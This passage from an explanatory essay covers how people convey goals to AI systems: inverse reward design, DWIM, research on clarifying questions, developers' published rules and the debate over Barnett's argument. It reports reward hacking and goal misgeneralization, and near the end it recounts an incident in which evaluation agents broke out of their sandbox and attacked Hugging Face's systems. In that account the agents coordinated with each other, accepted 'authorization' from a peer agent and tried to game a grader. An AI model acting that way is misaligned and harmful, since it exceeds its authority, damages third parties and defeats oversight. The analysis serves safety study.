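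A second experiment resembled the boat race. Two sensors had given matching readings of the target on every training map, just as scoring points and winning seem to go together to the designer of a racing game. On the new map, the sensors' readings differed for some squares. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors indicated.

### What the method needs to know

Inverse reward design needs a model of the designer, including which situations the designer considered. Suppose the machine wrongly assumes that the host knew it could edit fields. A host who minded such edits would then hardly ever have left out the penalty, because that leads to a list worth −14 to them. The same formula would now make the machine almost certain that the host doesn't mind, even though the host's score hasn't changed.

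The method also assumes that the score worked well in the situation the designer considered. It wouldn't help if the host had tested the score only on deletion and failed to notice that it drops one of the Marias. Its model of the designer's errors is simple too, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that people may make systematic ones. Their experiments did not have people write the scores.

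The list of features matters just as much. If no feature registers edited fields, no candidate goal can penalize them, and the machine can't be uncertain about whether they matter. The lava experiments show that the robot doesn't need a feature labeled "lava", but something in its measurements has to differ when lava is there. The true goal, or something close to it, must also be among the candidates. For a goal like "everyone I mean to invite is on the list", it is hard to see what the features would be.

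Caution also has drawbacks. A robot that avoids everything its designer didn't foresee will avoid an unexpected pot of gold along with the lava, and a cautious machine might never correct a misspelled address. The machine also needs a lot of computation, because it has to work out what behavior each candidate score would produce.

Later researchers tried to get more evidence from the designer. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate score for each of several settings, and these are combined into one estimate of the goal. A designer who thinks about self-driving cars only in clear weather may forget to make them slow down on wet roads, but would probably remember if asked to write a score for rain. The host could likewise write one score for a machine that deletes and another for one that edits. Somebody still has to think of each setting.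 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the machine would have to use its uncertainty to ask the designer further questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops that idea by having the designer choose between candidate scores.

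## Machines that interpret plain language and ask questions

In active inverse reward design, the machine questions a designer who has already written a score. In the fourth way of communicating a goal, the user makes an ordinary request and the machine has to work out what they meant. Programmers were trying this decades before language models existed.

### Do What I Mean

In the mid-1960s the computer scientist Warren Teitelman wrote DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", for users of the programming language Lisp, as part of a larger system for developing programs. In *PILOT*, he said he wanted users of that system to feel that they were giving the computer advice.

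DWIM ran when a program stopped with an error. If a programmer had misspelled a function's name, DWIM looked for a similar name that did exist, then made the correction itself or asked the programmer for a quick confirmation. Teitelman later applied the idea to CLISP, a looser notation that programmers could mix freely with ordinary Lisp. When an expression caused an error, the system searched it for CLISP and translated what it found. In 1981 Teitelman and his colleague Larry Masinter argued that users should feel they are talking to someone, so the system shouldn't stop them to ask for obvious information.

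Critics complained that DWIM's corrections suited only the typing mistakes Teitelman tended to make, and called it "Do What Teitelman Means" or "Damn Warren's Infernal Machine". According to the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, a colleague of his once typed a command to delete his editor's backup files, whose names ended in a dollar sign. There were none, so DWIM interpreted the command as one to delete everything and began deleting his files. He lost about half a dozen before he could stop it.

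*Automated programmering* (Teitelman, 1972) describes another of Teitelman's systems, which took over chores such as repairing errors and undoing changes. A wrong guess is less serious if the user can undo it with one command, so the machine can reasonably guess more often.

DWIM also acted only when an error occurred. A program that compares whole rows of the guest list runs without error, so DWIM would have left both Marias and both Smiths on the list.

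### A model's default reading

A language model interprets every request it receives. If the conversation gives no hint about which reading the user intends, the model uses its default reading, which is the one its training has made most likely.

A language model first learns common interpretations of requests from text, such as keeping one copy when someone asks it to remove duplicates. Companies then usually train the model further on human ratings. People compare two replies to the same request and choose the better one, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Its predictions then serve as the reward function for training the first model.

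Training on ratings can lead a model to always choose the most common reading of a request. Suppose 60 per cent of hosts want one row per email address and 40 per cent want one row per name, and each rating records whether a reply gave one randomly chosen host what they wanted. A model that matches on email in 60 per cent of its replies and on name in the rest satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of hosts. A model that always matches on email satisfies 60 per cent, so it earns more reward and training favours it. The other 40 per cent then get the wrong list every time. Real ratings are noisier, and a host who mentions names or households can still change the reading, but a host who types only seven words gets the answer that suited most other people.

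Raters also seldom know what the person who wrote the request wanted. Someone who sees the six rows and a tidy four-row result can't tell that John Smith is Jon's father. A reply that asks about the Smiths may look less helpful because it contains no list. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, likewise complain that people judging questions tend to reward fluent wording, not how much the question would clear up.

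### What a question is worth

A model given an unclear request can guess, state an assumption and carry on, or ask the user. Sometimes it can also look for the answer elsewhere, such as in the host's email, without taking up the user's time.

One way to value a question is by the uncertainty it removes. Deng and colleagues use the standard formula for expected information gain:

I(*G*; *A* | *Q*, *x*) = E[H(*G* | *x*) − H(*G* | *x*, *Q*, *A*)]

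*G* is the user's goal, *x* is the conversation so far, *Q* is the question and *A* is the answer. H is the remaining uncertainty in bits, and E is the average over the answers the user might give. If the guest-list request has eight equally likely readings, H starts at 3 bits, and each of the three TiCoder-style questions about particular guests removes 1 bit.

Most hosts want to keep one copy, though. If that reading is 95 per cent likely, the uncertainty is 0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits, so by this measure the question is hardly worth asking.

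But bits don't measure what a mistake costs. Suppose the host would need 40 minutes to repair a list that had lost every copy of the repeated guests. A 5 per cent risk of that costs 2 minutes on average, so a question that takes the host 1 minute is worth asking. If the host can undo the error in 5 minutes, the risk costs only 15 seconds on average, and the machine should go ahead. In general, a question is worthwhile if

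*p* × *R* > *q*

where *p* is the probability that the default reading is wrong, *R* is the time needed to repair the mistake and *q* is the time the question takes.

| Choice | Chance that the default is wrong | Repair time | Average cost of guessing | Worth a 1-minute question? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep one copy or none | 5% | 40 minutes | 2 minutes | Yes |
| Keep one copy or none | 5% | 5 minutes | 15 seconds | No |
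| Which fields to match, four equally likely options | 75% | 5 minutes | 3 minutes 45 seconds | Yes |

The rule assumes that the answer resolves the ambiguity. If the host could give a useful answer only half the time, the first question in the table would save 1 minute on average instead of 2, and asking it would gain nothing.

Stating an assumption helps by lowering *R*. If the reply notes that matching on email removed John Smith, the host can put him back at once instead of discovering the problem after printing the seating plan. Reading the note takes a few seconds. The user must read it before anything irreversible happens, so a note is a poor substitute for a question when the same agent is about to send the invitations.

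### Ambiguous questions and direct answers

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models notice ambiguity and whether they act on it. They took 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, the collection of Google searches; 425 had one answer and 575 had several. In one setting, ten models responded to each question, and GPT-5 nano checked whether the reply contained a clarifying question. In the other, the models labeled each question as ambiguous or unambiguous. The table shows the results for five of the models, in percentages.

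| Model | Ambiguous questions it labeled ambiguous | Clear questions it labeled ambiguous | Ambiguous questions to which it replied with a question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 |

None of the ten models asked for clarification on more than 4.9 per cent of the ambiguous questions. Giving them relevant Wikipedia passages raised their average accuracy on these questions from 46 to 55 per cent, but no model asked for clarification more often, and most did so less often. Su and Cardie conclude that models recognize ambiguity but rarely show it, and suggest that reward training has taught them not to.

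The finding about behavior is clear, but the evidence that models can recognize ambiguity is weaker. GPT-4.1 labeled three-quarters of the ambiguous questions correctly, but it also labeled half of the clear ones ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B gave that label to about the same share of both groups, so it could hardly tell them apart. The largest difference between the two groups for any model was about 24 percentage points. Some of the apparent mistakes may come from the labels in AmbigQA, whose annotators often disagreed about how many answers a question had. But many of these models seem to lean toward answering "ambiguous" whenever they are asked about ambiguity.

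The explanation about rewards is plausible, but Su and Cardie didn't train any models to test it. Their setup also discouraged questions, because the prompt asked for an answer and the exchange ended after one reply. Answering directly is often sensible anyway, as with the question about the first Harry Potter film.

The models are now old. The OpenAI models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1. It is unclear which Claude models were used, because the main text lists version 3.5 and an appendix lists 4.5.

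### Research agents

A wrong guess matters more when an agent spends a long time acting on it. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied research agents, which search the web over many steps and write a report with citations. They first collected queries from three junior researchers who used DR Tulu, an openly available agent, for two weeks. The agent couldn't hold a conversation, so the junior researchers rewrote the whole query whenever a report was unsatisfactory.

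Of 203 rewritten queries, 176 contained information that was missing from the first attempt. The researcher had left out the scope, such as a period or a population, in 45 per cent of these, a precise technical term in 37 per cent, and a preference about the answer in 33 per cent. These figures don't show how often people write incomplete queries, because the collection includes only queries that had already failed, all from three people.

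Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from the queries in three existing benchmarks to create a framework called UNDERSPEC-DR. They ran DR Tulu, Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 on both versions of each query, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored every report against what the original query asked for. On the largest benchmark, ResearchQA, removing all three kinds of information cut GPT-5.4's score from 0.61 to 0.215, and the other two agents' scores fell by about the same proportion.

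The reports remained well supported, however, with no significant fall in the share of citations that backed up their claims. One query asked about treating bleeding after a tonsillectomy with tranexamic acid, inhaled as a mist. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs. A reader could check every reference in that report without learning that it answered a different question.

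The agents' searches suggest where the replacement details came from. When queries were incomplete, fewer search terms came from the user's words, and more came from neither the user nor the documents the agent had retrieved. Wen and colleagues attribute the terms from neither source to what the model learned in training. The agents were filling the gaps with this learned material, much as the default reading would predict.

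The three agents seldom mentioned that information was missing. On ResearchQA queries with everything removed, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 18.1 per cent of runs, stated an assumption in 7.6 per cent and showed no sign of noticing in the remaining 74.3 per cent. The other two agents asked in about 1 per cent of runs or fewer.

In three of the four conditions, runs that stated an assumption lost more quality than runs that didn't notice the gap. As Wen and colleagues suggest, this is probably because agents notice larger gaps more often, and those are harder to fill by guessing. The result therefore doesn't show that stating assumptions makes reports worse.

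Some of the runs in which the model asked no question may also have been reasonable. A query about a drug for bleeding in general makes sense on its own, and nothing in it indicates that the original mentioned tonsils. Wen and colleagues checked that the shortened queries sounded natural, but not whether a reader could tell that something was missing.

### Long tasks with someone to ask

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, tested whether missing details matter by having agents attempt tasks without them. They took three sets of long tasks, covering office work, software repair and the use of online tools, and had a language model delete one or two details from each request. Agents then attempted each shortened task several times. If every attempt failed, the missing detail was essential. If every attempt succeeded, the agents could infer it. If every attempt reached the same sensible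 result, but not the original one, the deletion had created a new task, which Pu and colleagues dropped. For instance, deleting the age range from "find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves "find me all users", a clear request for something else. They kept 285 shortened tasks.

The agents could also use a tool to question a simulated user, which was another language model that knew the deleted details and answered only questions about them. The table shows the percentage of tasks in the online-tools set that the agent solved at least once in three attempts.

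| Model | Full request | Details deleted | Details deleted, user available | Attempts in which it asked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 | 63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50 |

The first column is so high because Pu and colleagues chose tasks that three of these models could solve. An agent that solved a task once may fail it the next time, so part of the drop in the second column would have happened anyway. Even so, every model clearly did better when it could ask questions.

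The models varied a great deal in how much they asked. GPT-5.2 asked questions in nearly every attempt, usually more than once. A model acting as judge found unnecessary questions in 38 per cent of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked any, the highest share of any model. The two Gemini models more often asked too little.

In software repair, an agent can often recover a missing detail by reading the code, but asking the user can still help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions in only 11 per cent of attempts and solved 79 per cent of the tasks with or without a user. GPT-5.2 asked in 81 per cent of attempts and solved 91 per cent of the tasks with a user, up from 69 per cent without one.

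Pu and colleagues found that vaguely mentioning a detail could do more harm than omitting it. When a request mentioned "the file" without naming it, agents often confidently chose one, but the missing information was easier to notice if the request didn't mention a file.

They also told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that its user was either a supervisor waiting to answer questions or a busy executive who shouldn't be disturbed over minor details. Over 300 attempts, the model asked the supervisor 266 questions and the executive 124. Its average progress through the tasks rose by 25.6 percentage points with the supervisor and 16.7 with the executive, so the additional questions helped less on average. The model also asked more questions when the deleted detail was essential than when it could be inferred. This suggests that such a model roughly weighs *p* × *R* against *q* when the prompt gives it an idea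 of *q*. But nobody measured how much time a real supervisor or executive would have lost.

### Which questions help

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) tested an agent on fixing reported bugs in software. They removed information from the reports, such as error messages, the expected behavior or the software version. Over 700 reports, the share of bugs the agent fixed fell from 43.8 to 23.7 per cent when information was missing.

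To see which kind of information mattered most, they calculated Shapley values, which come from game theory and measure each kind's average effect on the prediction across all the combinations in which it could appear. Error messages had the largest value, at 0.183, followed by details of how to make the fix, at 0.098. The expected behavior came fifth of the six kinds, at 0.057. The ranking is tentative because the uncertainty intervals overlap, but it makes sense that error messages came first, since they often point to the place in the code where something went wrong.

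The user must also be able to answer the question. Most people who report a bug can share an error message or run a command, but few know the order in which a program's internal components run. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the full bug report contained the answer. By this standard, even GPT-5's questions were answerable only 37 per cent of the time, though real users may know things they left out of their reports.

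They then trained a small model, based on Qwen3 8B, to ask questions before the agent began work. They rewarded it for questions that were specific, answerable, not redundant, and about the more valuable kinds of information. The table shows results on 250 bug reports, with a simulated user who answered questions using the full report.

| Who asked the questions | Average number of questions | Bugs fixed (per cent) |
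| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6 |
| The trained 8B model | 3.0 | 36.8 |
| Nobody, but with the full report | 0 | 41.6 |

GPT-5 and the small model differed by three bugs, which is too few to rank them. The small model asked about 40 per cent fewer questions and made up three-quarters of the loss caused by the missing information. In one case a user complained of stray spaces in a PDF. The small model asked for a screenshot, an example and the software versions. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces were explicit or came from the typesetting program's internal spacing, which few users would know.

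A version trained without the reward for answerable questions fixed 24.4 per cent of the bugs, hardly better than asking nothing, even though it asked 2.5 questions on average. This is one reason to consider whether the user can answer a question when deciding if it is worth the time.

### Training a model to ask

Telling a model to ask for clarification when necessary often doesn't work. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tried several prompts on Qwen2.5-7B using PACIFIC, a set of questions about companies' financial tables. About 16 per cent of the questions are ambiguous, usually because they don't specify the year. When the prompt let the model choose whether to ask, it asked for clarification on 32.9 per cent of the ambiguous questions and 41.0 per cent of the clear ones, which is worse than choosing at random.

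Li and colleagues' method, CIGAsk, uses reinforcement learning with two extra rewards on top of the one for a correct final answer. The first teaches the model what to ask. After the user replies, a frozen copy of the model calculates the probability of the correct answer with the reply and without it, and the reward depends on the ratio:

IG = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

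If the correct answer has a probability of 0.4 without the reply and 0.8 with it, the reward is 0.3 times the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.4 (0.69), or about 0.21. A question that brings no new information gets no reward. In one example, a user asked for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table had figures for both 2018 and 2019. The untrained model asked for "more context", got no new information and gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

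The second reward teaches the model when to ask.

| Query | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

After training, the 7B model asked for clarification on 87.3 per cent of the ambiguous questions and 26.0 per cent of the clear ones. Its answers scored 0.795 for word overlap with the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, while a model that always answered immediately scored 0.312. Without the second reward, the model asked for clarification on only 17.1 per cent of the ambiguous questions. Without the first, it did so on 76.3 per cent of them but made less use of the replies.

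Even this trained model asks for clarification too often. Out of 1,000 such questions, about 160 would be ambiguous and 840 clear. The model would ask for clarification on about 140 of the ambiguous ones and 218 of the clear ones. About three in five of its clarifying questions would therefore be unnecessary, and a host might well stop reading them.

Asking a clarifying question every time can be worse than never asking. A prompt that made the model ask before every answer scored 0.177 on the PACIFIC benchmark, compared with 0.312 for answering at once. It also did worse on a second benchmark but slightly better on a third, where 79 per cent of the questions were ambiguous.

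Deng and colleagues found a similar pattern with an agent that handles simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. An untrained helper model asked 4.2 questions per task and didn't raise the agent's success rate. After training on information gain, it asked 1.3, and success rose from 15.4 to 17.8 per cent, a small improvement on 165 tasks. They also had to make the simulated user stricter during training, because a user who reveals everything in reply to a vague question teaches the model to ask vague questions.

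The two teams disagree about which model should score the questions. Deng and colleagues let the model in training judge its own questions, so that the reward reflects its uncertainty. Li and colleagues argue that such a reward shifts as the model changes, and when they tried it, the overall score fell from 0.795 to 0.607. This result favors a judge that stays fixed during training, but it comes from a single training run on one benchmark. Li and colleagues' method needs someone to label the training questions as ambiguous or clear. In both studies, the users were language models that answered cooperatively.

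It's hard to tell whether newer models are better at deciding when to ask. GPT-5.4 asked far more often than the models in Su and Cardie's test, and GPT-5.2 asked in nearly every attempt at some of LHAW's tasks. But LHAW gave its agents a tool for asking, while Su and Cardie's models answered quiz-like questions, so the study designs explain some of the difference. None of these studies tested Claude Opus 5.5 or any GPT-6 model. Further training can also change a model's behavior, and so can one sentence in the prompt, as in the busy executive example.

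### Developers' published rules

AI companies also publish how they want their models to handle unclear requests. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, which it revises every few months. In the versions from late 2025, OpenAI tells its models to follow the intent of an instruction as well as its literal wording, and to consider goals and preferences that the user probably has but hasn't mentioned. Its advice on when to ask is close to the arithmetic above, in that a model should consider how much a question would burden the user and how much harm a misunderstanding could do. If the request is reasonably clear, or a mistake would do little harm, the model should usually make a sensible assumption and proceed.

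For agents, the same versions add a scope of autonomy, which the user and agent should agree on. It covers which smaller goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, how much time and money it may spend, and which decisions need the user's approval. The agent may think about the user's larger aims but shouldn't pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor imply.

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, to attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards, and to stay within the task and authority they have given it. Because waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to avoid the delay, such as asking a question while continuing with other work, or making choices that people can easily see and reverse. It considers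 a pause most worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action.

These rules state what the companies want, but agents sometimes exceed their authority. The model must also estimate how likely a misreading is and how much harm it would do. For the guest list, though, both companies' rules lead to the same behavior. An agent that has a copy of the file can match on email, remove John Smith and report what it did. If it is about to overwrite the only copy or send the invitations, it should first ask whether Jon and John are the same man.

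## Understanding a request and acting on it

Suppose the agent does ask, and the host replies that Jon and John Smith are father and son and that both should be on the list. The request is now clear, so if John is still missing from the finished list, the host's wording isn't the cause.

### Three reasons for a wrong list

The agent may have misunderstood the request. It may have understood the request but been unable to carry it out. Or it may have understood the request and been able to carry it out, but done something else. The host sees the same list in all three cases, so telling them apart requires a test.

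| Failure | What happened to John Smith | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misreading | The agent thought a father and son at one address should share an invitation, so it merged their rows | Before the agent starts, ask it to pick the right list from several examples |
| Lack of ability | The agent meant to keep him but lost his row while copying out 3,000 names | State the rule exactly, take away any time limit and let the agent try repeatedly |
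| Doing something else | A script scores the list by how few addresses repeat, and the agent deleted him to raise the score | Keep the request the same and remove the script |

The tests are more useful together. Suppose the agent picks the right example in 95 runs out of 100, produces the right list in 90 runs without the script, and produces it in only 60 with the script. Misreading and lack of ability can account for the 10 failures that happen without the script. The other 30 appear only when there is a score to raise. The host still can't be certain of the cause, because an agent might reasonably take the script as a sign that the host now wants one row per address, which would make those 30 failures misreadings. The host could check by saying in the request that the score doesn't matter.

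Asking a model what it understood can also change what it does next, and models seldom act on ambiguities they may recognize when asked. So an agent that picks the right example may not have used that knowledge when it made the list.

OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, a model that writes code, makes a similar test part of its definition of misalignment. A model is misaligned if it can produce what the user wants, and can tell that apart from what the user doesn't want, but still produces something the user doesn't want. Codex met this definition because, when a prompt contained code with subtle bugs, it wrote worse code than it was able to.

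Jan Leike, one of that paper's many authors, has led alignment research at OpenAI and later at Anthropic. In a 2018 paper, he and his colleagues defined the alignment problem as making agents behave in accordance with the user's intentions. On this view, reading a request correctly and acting on it are two parts of one job. The target is also fairly modest, since a host's intentions about a guest list are much simpler than everything people value. But those intentions include things the host will hardly think to mention, such as that the agent won't lie to the guests or break into the caterer's computer.

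### Barnett's argument

For years, people who worried about advanced AI argued that such unstated wishes would make it very hard to give a machine a safe goal. Language models now seem to know most of them. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, asks what the earlier writers should conclude from this, in particular Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of MIRI. His argument has four steps:

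1. MIRI's writers thought that two things would be hard. One was to specify a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does. The other was to make an AI care about what that function recommends.
2. GPT-4 usually gives sensible answers to moral questions, and it usually does what people mean instead of what they literally say.
3. People can therefore ask such a model whether an outcome is good or bad, and its successors will soon be good enough to serve as the function.
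4. So the first of the two hard things was easier than MIRI's writers expected, and they should think alignment somewhat easier overall.

Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI's writers ever expected an advanced AI to misunderstand those values. His third step depends on the difference between a system that understands values and one that people can consult about them. A system that understands values might still lie or stay silent, whereas GPT-4 gives its judgments in words that anyone can read and check.

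### What the earlier writers claimed

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), the essay people cite most often on this subject, is only partly about machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a chosen outcome happens. In his example, your mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't accept English, so you show it her photograph and set it to favor outcomes in which she is farther from the building's center. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

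Ruling out explosions doesn't help, because then she falls from a second-floor window and breaks her neck. You could go on adding conditions about her health, her state of mind, the family dog and the lives of strangers. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He adds that this morality is finite, and that some computer program could in principle reproduce every judgment you would make, but even the shortest such program would be long.

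The Outcome Pump has no intelligence, so the story can't show that an intelligent machine would fail to understand the wish. In a May 2024 note, Yudkowsky complains that people had been misrepresenting the essay as an argument for that claim. He writes that it is about how complex human values are, which matters because it affects how much a designer has to build into a machine's goals.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) separates the two issues more clearly. A machine with the goal of making people smile might paralyze their faces into permanent grins. Bostrom notes that it may understand that its programmers meant something else, but it would still pursue the goal they wrote, and would take their intention into account only as a means to that goal. He also thought the goal itself would be very hard to write, because a definition of happiness would ultimately have to consist of things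 a programming language contains, such as mathematical operations and memory addresses.

MIRI's published plans also contain both ideas. Barnett quotes a technical agenda according to which writing out the full intentions of a machine's operators is "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks". According to the same passage, a machine smart enough to work out the intended goal may still not adopt it, just as people know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway. Under the agenda's proposal, machines would learn people's preferences from data, much as they learn to recognize cats. Soares wrote in 2016 that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human would be "no easy task", which is probably the best single piece of evidence for Barnett's first step.

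So the first step is right about writing values down and about getting them out of a model in usable form. Neither Bostrom nor MIRI thought a superintelligence would be too stupid to understand people, but they seem to have been wrong about the order of events. Barnett quotes an admission from MIRI's side that its writers hadn't expected machines to have language skills like GPT-4's so long before they could match people at general science.

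### Knowing and caring

Yudkowsky replied under Barnett's post that he thought the hard part was shaping what a superintelligence prefers, and that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get one to predict what people approve of. In his view, complexity matters for preferences because a long, intricate pattern is harder and more dangerous to get into them than a single bit.

Soares has similarly written that most of the alignment problem lies in directing a powerful mind toward any goal at all, and that choosing the goal is the smaller part. If he is right, Barnett's conclusion could be true and still barely change the overall difficulty of alignment.

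The title of Bensinger's 2013 essay, "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care", sums up this position. Barnett points out that the essay's genie isn't disobedient. It cares only too much about the goal its programmers wrote, but not about what they meant by it. Bensinger considered the obvious remedy of telling the machine to become friendly once it is clever enough to know what "friendly" means. He objected that someone has to write that instruction in code before the machine knows what the word means.

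Language models have weakened this objection. A model has a good grasp of what people mean by "friendly" before its developers train it to behave in any particular way, so they don't have to define the word in code. They still have to make sure that the later training makes the model act on that understanding, which Bensinger and his colleagues consider the hardest part.

Bensinger gives a reason to expect that giving a machine the right preferences will be hard. When a machine has false beliefs, he says, reality "bites back". A machine that is wrong about chemistry will make bad predictions, and it will probably reason badly elsewhere too. But a machine with the wrong preferences can predict just as well. Suppose one agent wants the host's guests to get their invitations and another wants the host's approval. Both will keep John Smith on the list, and they will behave differently only where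 the host can't check, so the host has no reason to correct either of them.

The commenter 1a3orn objected that this depends on the training. If developers penalize bad conduct as thoroughly as false predictions, training corrects both equally, and the corrections become finer as the model's mistakes become smaller. This seems right for conduct that somebody can recognize as bad. Bensinger's side replies that a machine with an unrelated goal could learn that pleasing its trainers serves that goal, and it would then do nothing in training for them to penalize.

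Another objection applies Goodhart's law to Barnett's third step. Soares distinguishes answering everyday moral questions from picking out ideas that stay good under heavy optimization. Suppose a language model judges guest lists and wrongly approves one strange list in 10,000. A host who shows it a few ordinary lists will never notice. A machine that searches a million strange lists will find about 100 that the judge wrongly approves, and it will choose one of them if the judge rates it above the honest list.

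One critic in the thread compared Barnett's proposal to a program that dials a random telephone number and asks whoever answers what is good. That program is also short, but nobody thinks it solves the problem. Other commenters found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the telephone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model can be part of the system that makes it. Barnett responded by offering to bet against anyone who thought that AI systems would not soon be able to tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people can.

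That bet wouldn't settle whether a system cares, and it isn't obvious what would. One commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. Another, Vojta Kovarik, thought that present models do care about our preferences in some sense, and that the question is whether they would still do so in new situations and over long tasks under strong pressure to succeed. That question has the advantage of being testable.

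### Directing agents in plain language

In 2023 the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini made a more hopeful argument in "Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe". They use "language agent" to mean a program that is built around a language model and stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. At each step the program gives the model the relevant sentences, and the model works out what to do next.

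They compare these agents with systems that learn their goals from a reward function. Such a system may have a badly chosen reward, as with the boat that circled in a lagoon collecting points. It may also learn the wrong goal from a good reward. In one well-known experiment, a system learned to play a game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the system often ran to the right-hand end anyway. People usually can't tell by inspecting such a system what goal it has learned.

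A language agent seems to avoid these problems. Its designer can write "fetch the coin" because the model already has a concept of a coin. If told to get someone's mother out of a burning building, it wouldn't consider blowing the building up. Its plans are written in sentences, so people can read them before it acts.

The weakest point is the assumption that the agent pursues the goal written in the file. The model that reads the file has been trained on rewards, much more heavily since 2023, so a habit of raising the score can come back whatever the file contains. The frontier models that METR tested for cheating were all given their tasks in plain language.

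The written plans may also be incomplete or misleading, since a model can act for reasons that it doesn't write down. And a goal stored as a sentence is easy for others to change, because anything the agent reads, including a message from another agent, is text like its instructions.

Language agents could still be safer than systems trained on rewards alone, but these objections mean that the advantage depends on how companies train the model and on whether anyone reads what it writes.

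### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented test so far happened by accident. In July 2026 OpenAI ran several models on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Many found ways around both limits, and some broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

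Two accounts appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research (2026). The independent investigation found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

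The agents seem to have understood the task. Investigators could read the reasoning that the agents wrote out before they acted. One agent wrote that its instructions were to exploit the target, "not external HF". Another described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" but continued in order to get the solution. Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents realized the activity was out of scope and unethical, and joined anyway because they expected the shared research to be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

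Lack of ability was a major cause of the misconduct, not an alternative explanation for it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Some were probably impossible, because the flaw they involved couldn't be exploited in the required way. Agents that couldn't complete a task as intended looked for another way to get a passing score.

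The agents were also wrong about the scoring. Most had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. They had read that the scorer would also check how they got it, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn more about that check. According to OpenAI, its own version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved any result. The agents understood the request well but acted on a mistaken belief about the grading.

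OpenAI also says the tasks had no safe exit, meaning agents had no accepted way to report that a task couldn't be done. After the incident, it built a test of how readily models attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. The attack rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. That is evidence against the idea of a machine pursuing a goal of its own regardless of what people tell it. But the comparison changed the instructions and the software together, so it doesn't show how much the instructions contributed.

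Many of the agents had worked out for themselves that Hugging Face was off limits. An explicit rule would have given them the same information, so the lack of one doesn't fully explain their behavior. Some did act on what they had worked out. One wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical" and that it wouldn't take part, and others refused or argued against particular tactics. The refusals are hard to count because Wijk and colleagues studied only agents that had used the message board. An agent that looked at it and left without writing anything wouldn't appear in their data.

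The hardest case to classify concerns permission. One agent stopped because it thought it shouldn't do unauthorized harm to real systems. Then another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and continued. It understood that it needed permission, but accepted it from an agent with no right to give it. This could be an honest mistake about who was in charge, or the agent may have taken the first excuse available. Its written reasoning is consistent with both. Either would be a serious failure under Leike's definition, because an agent that follows intentions has to know whose intentions count.

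### How far the evidence goes

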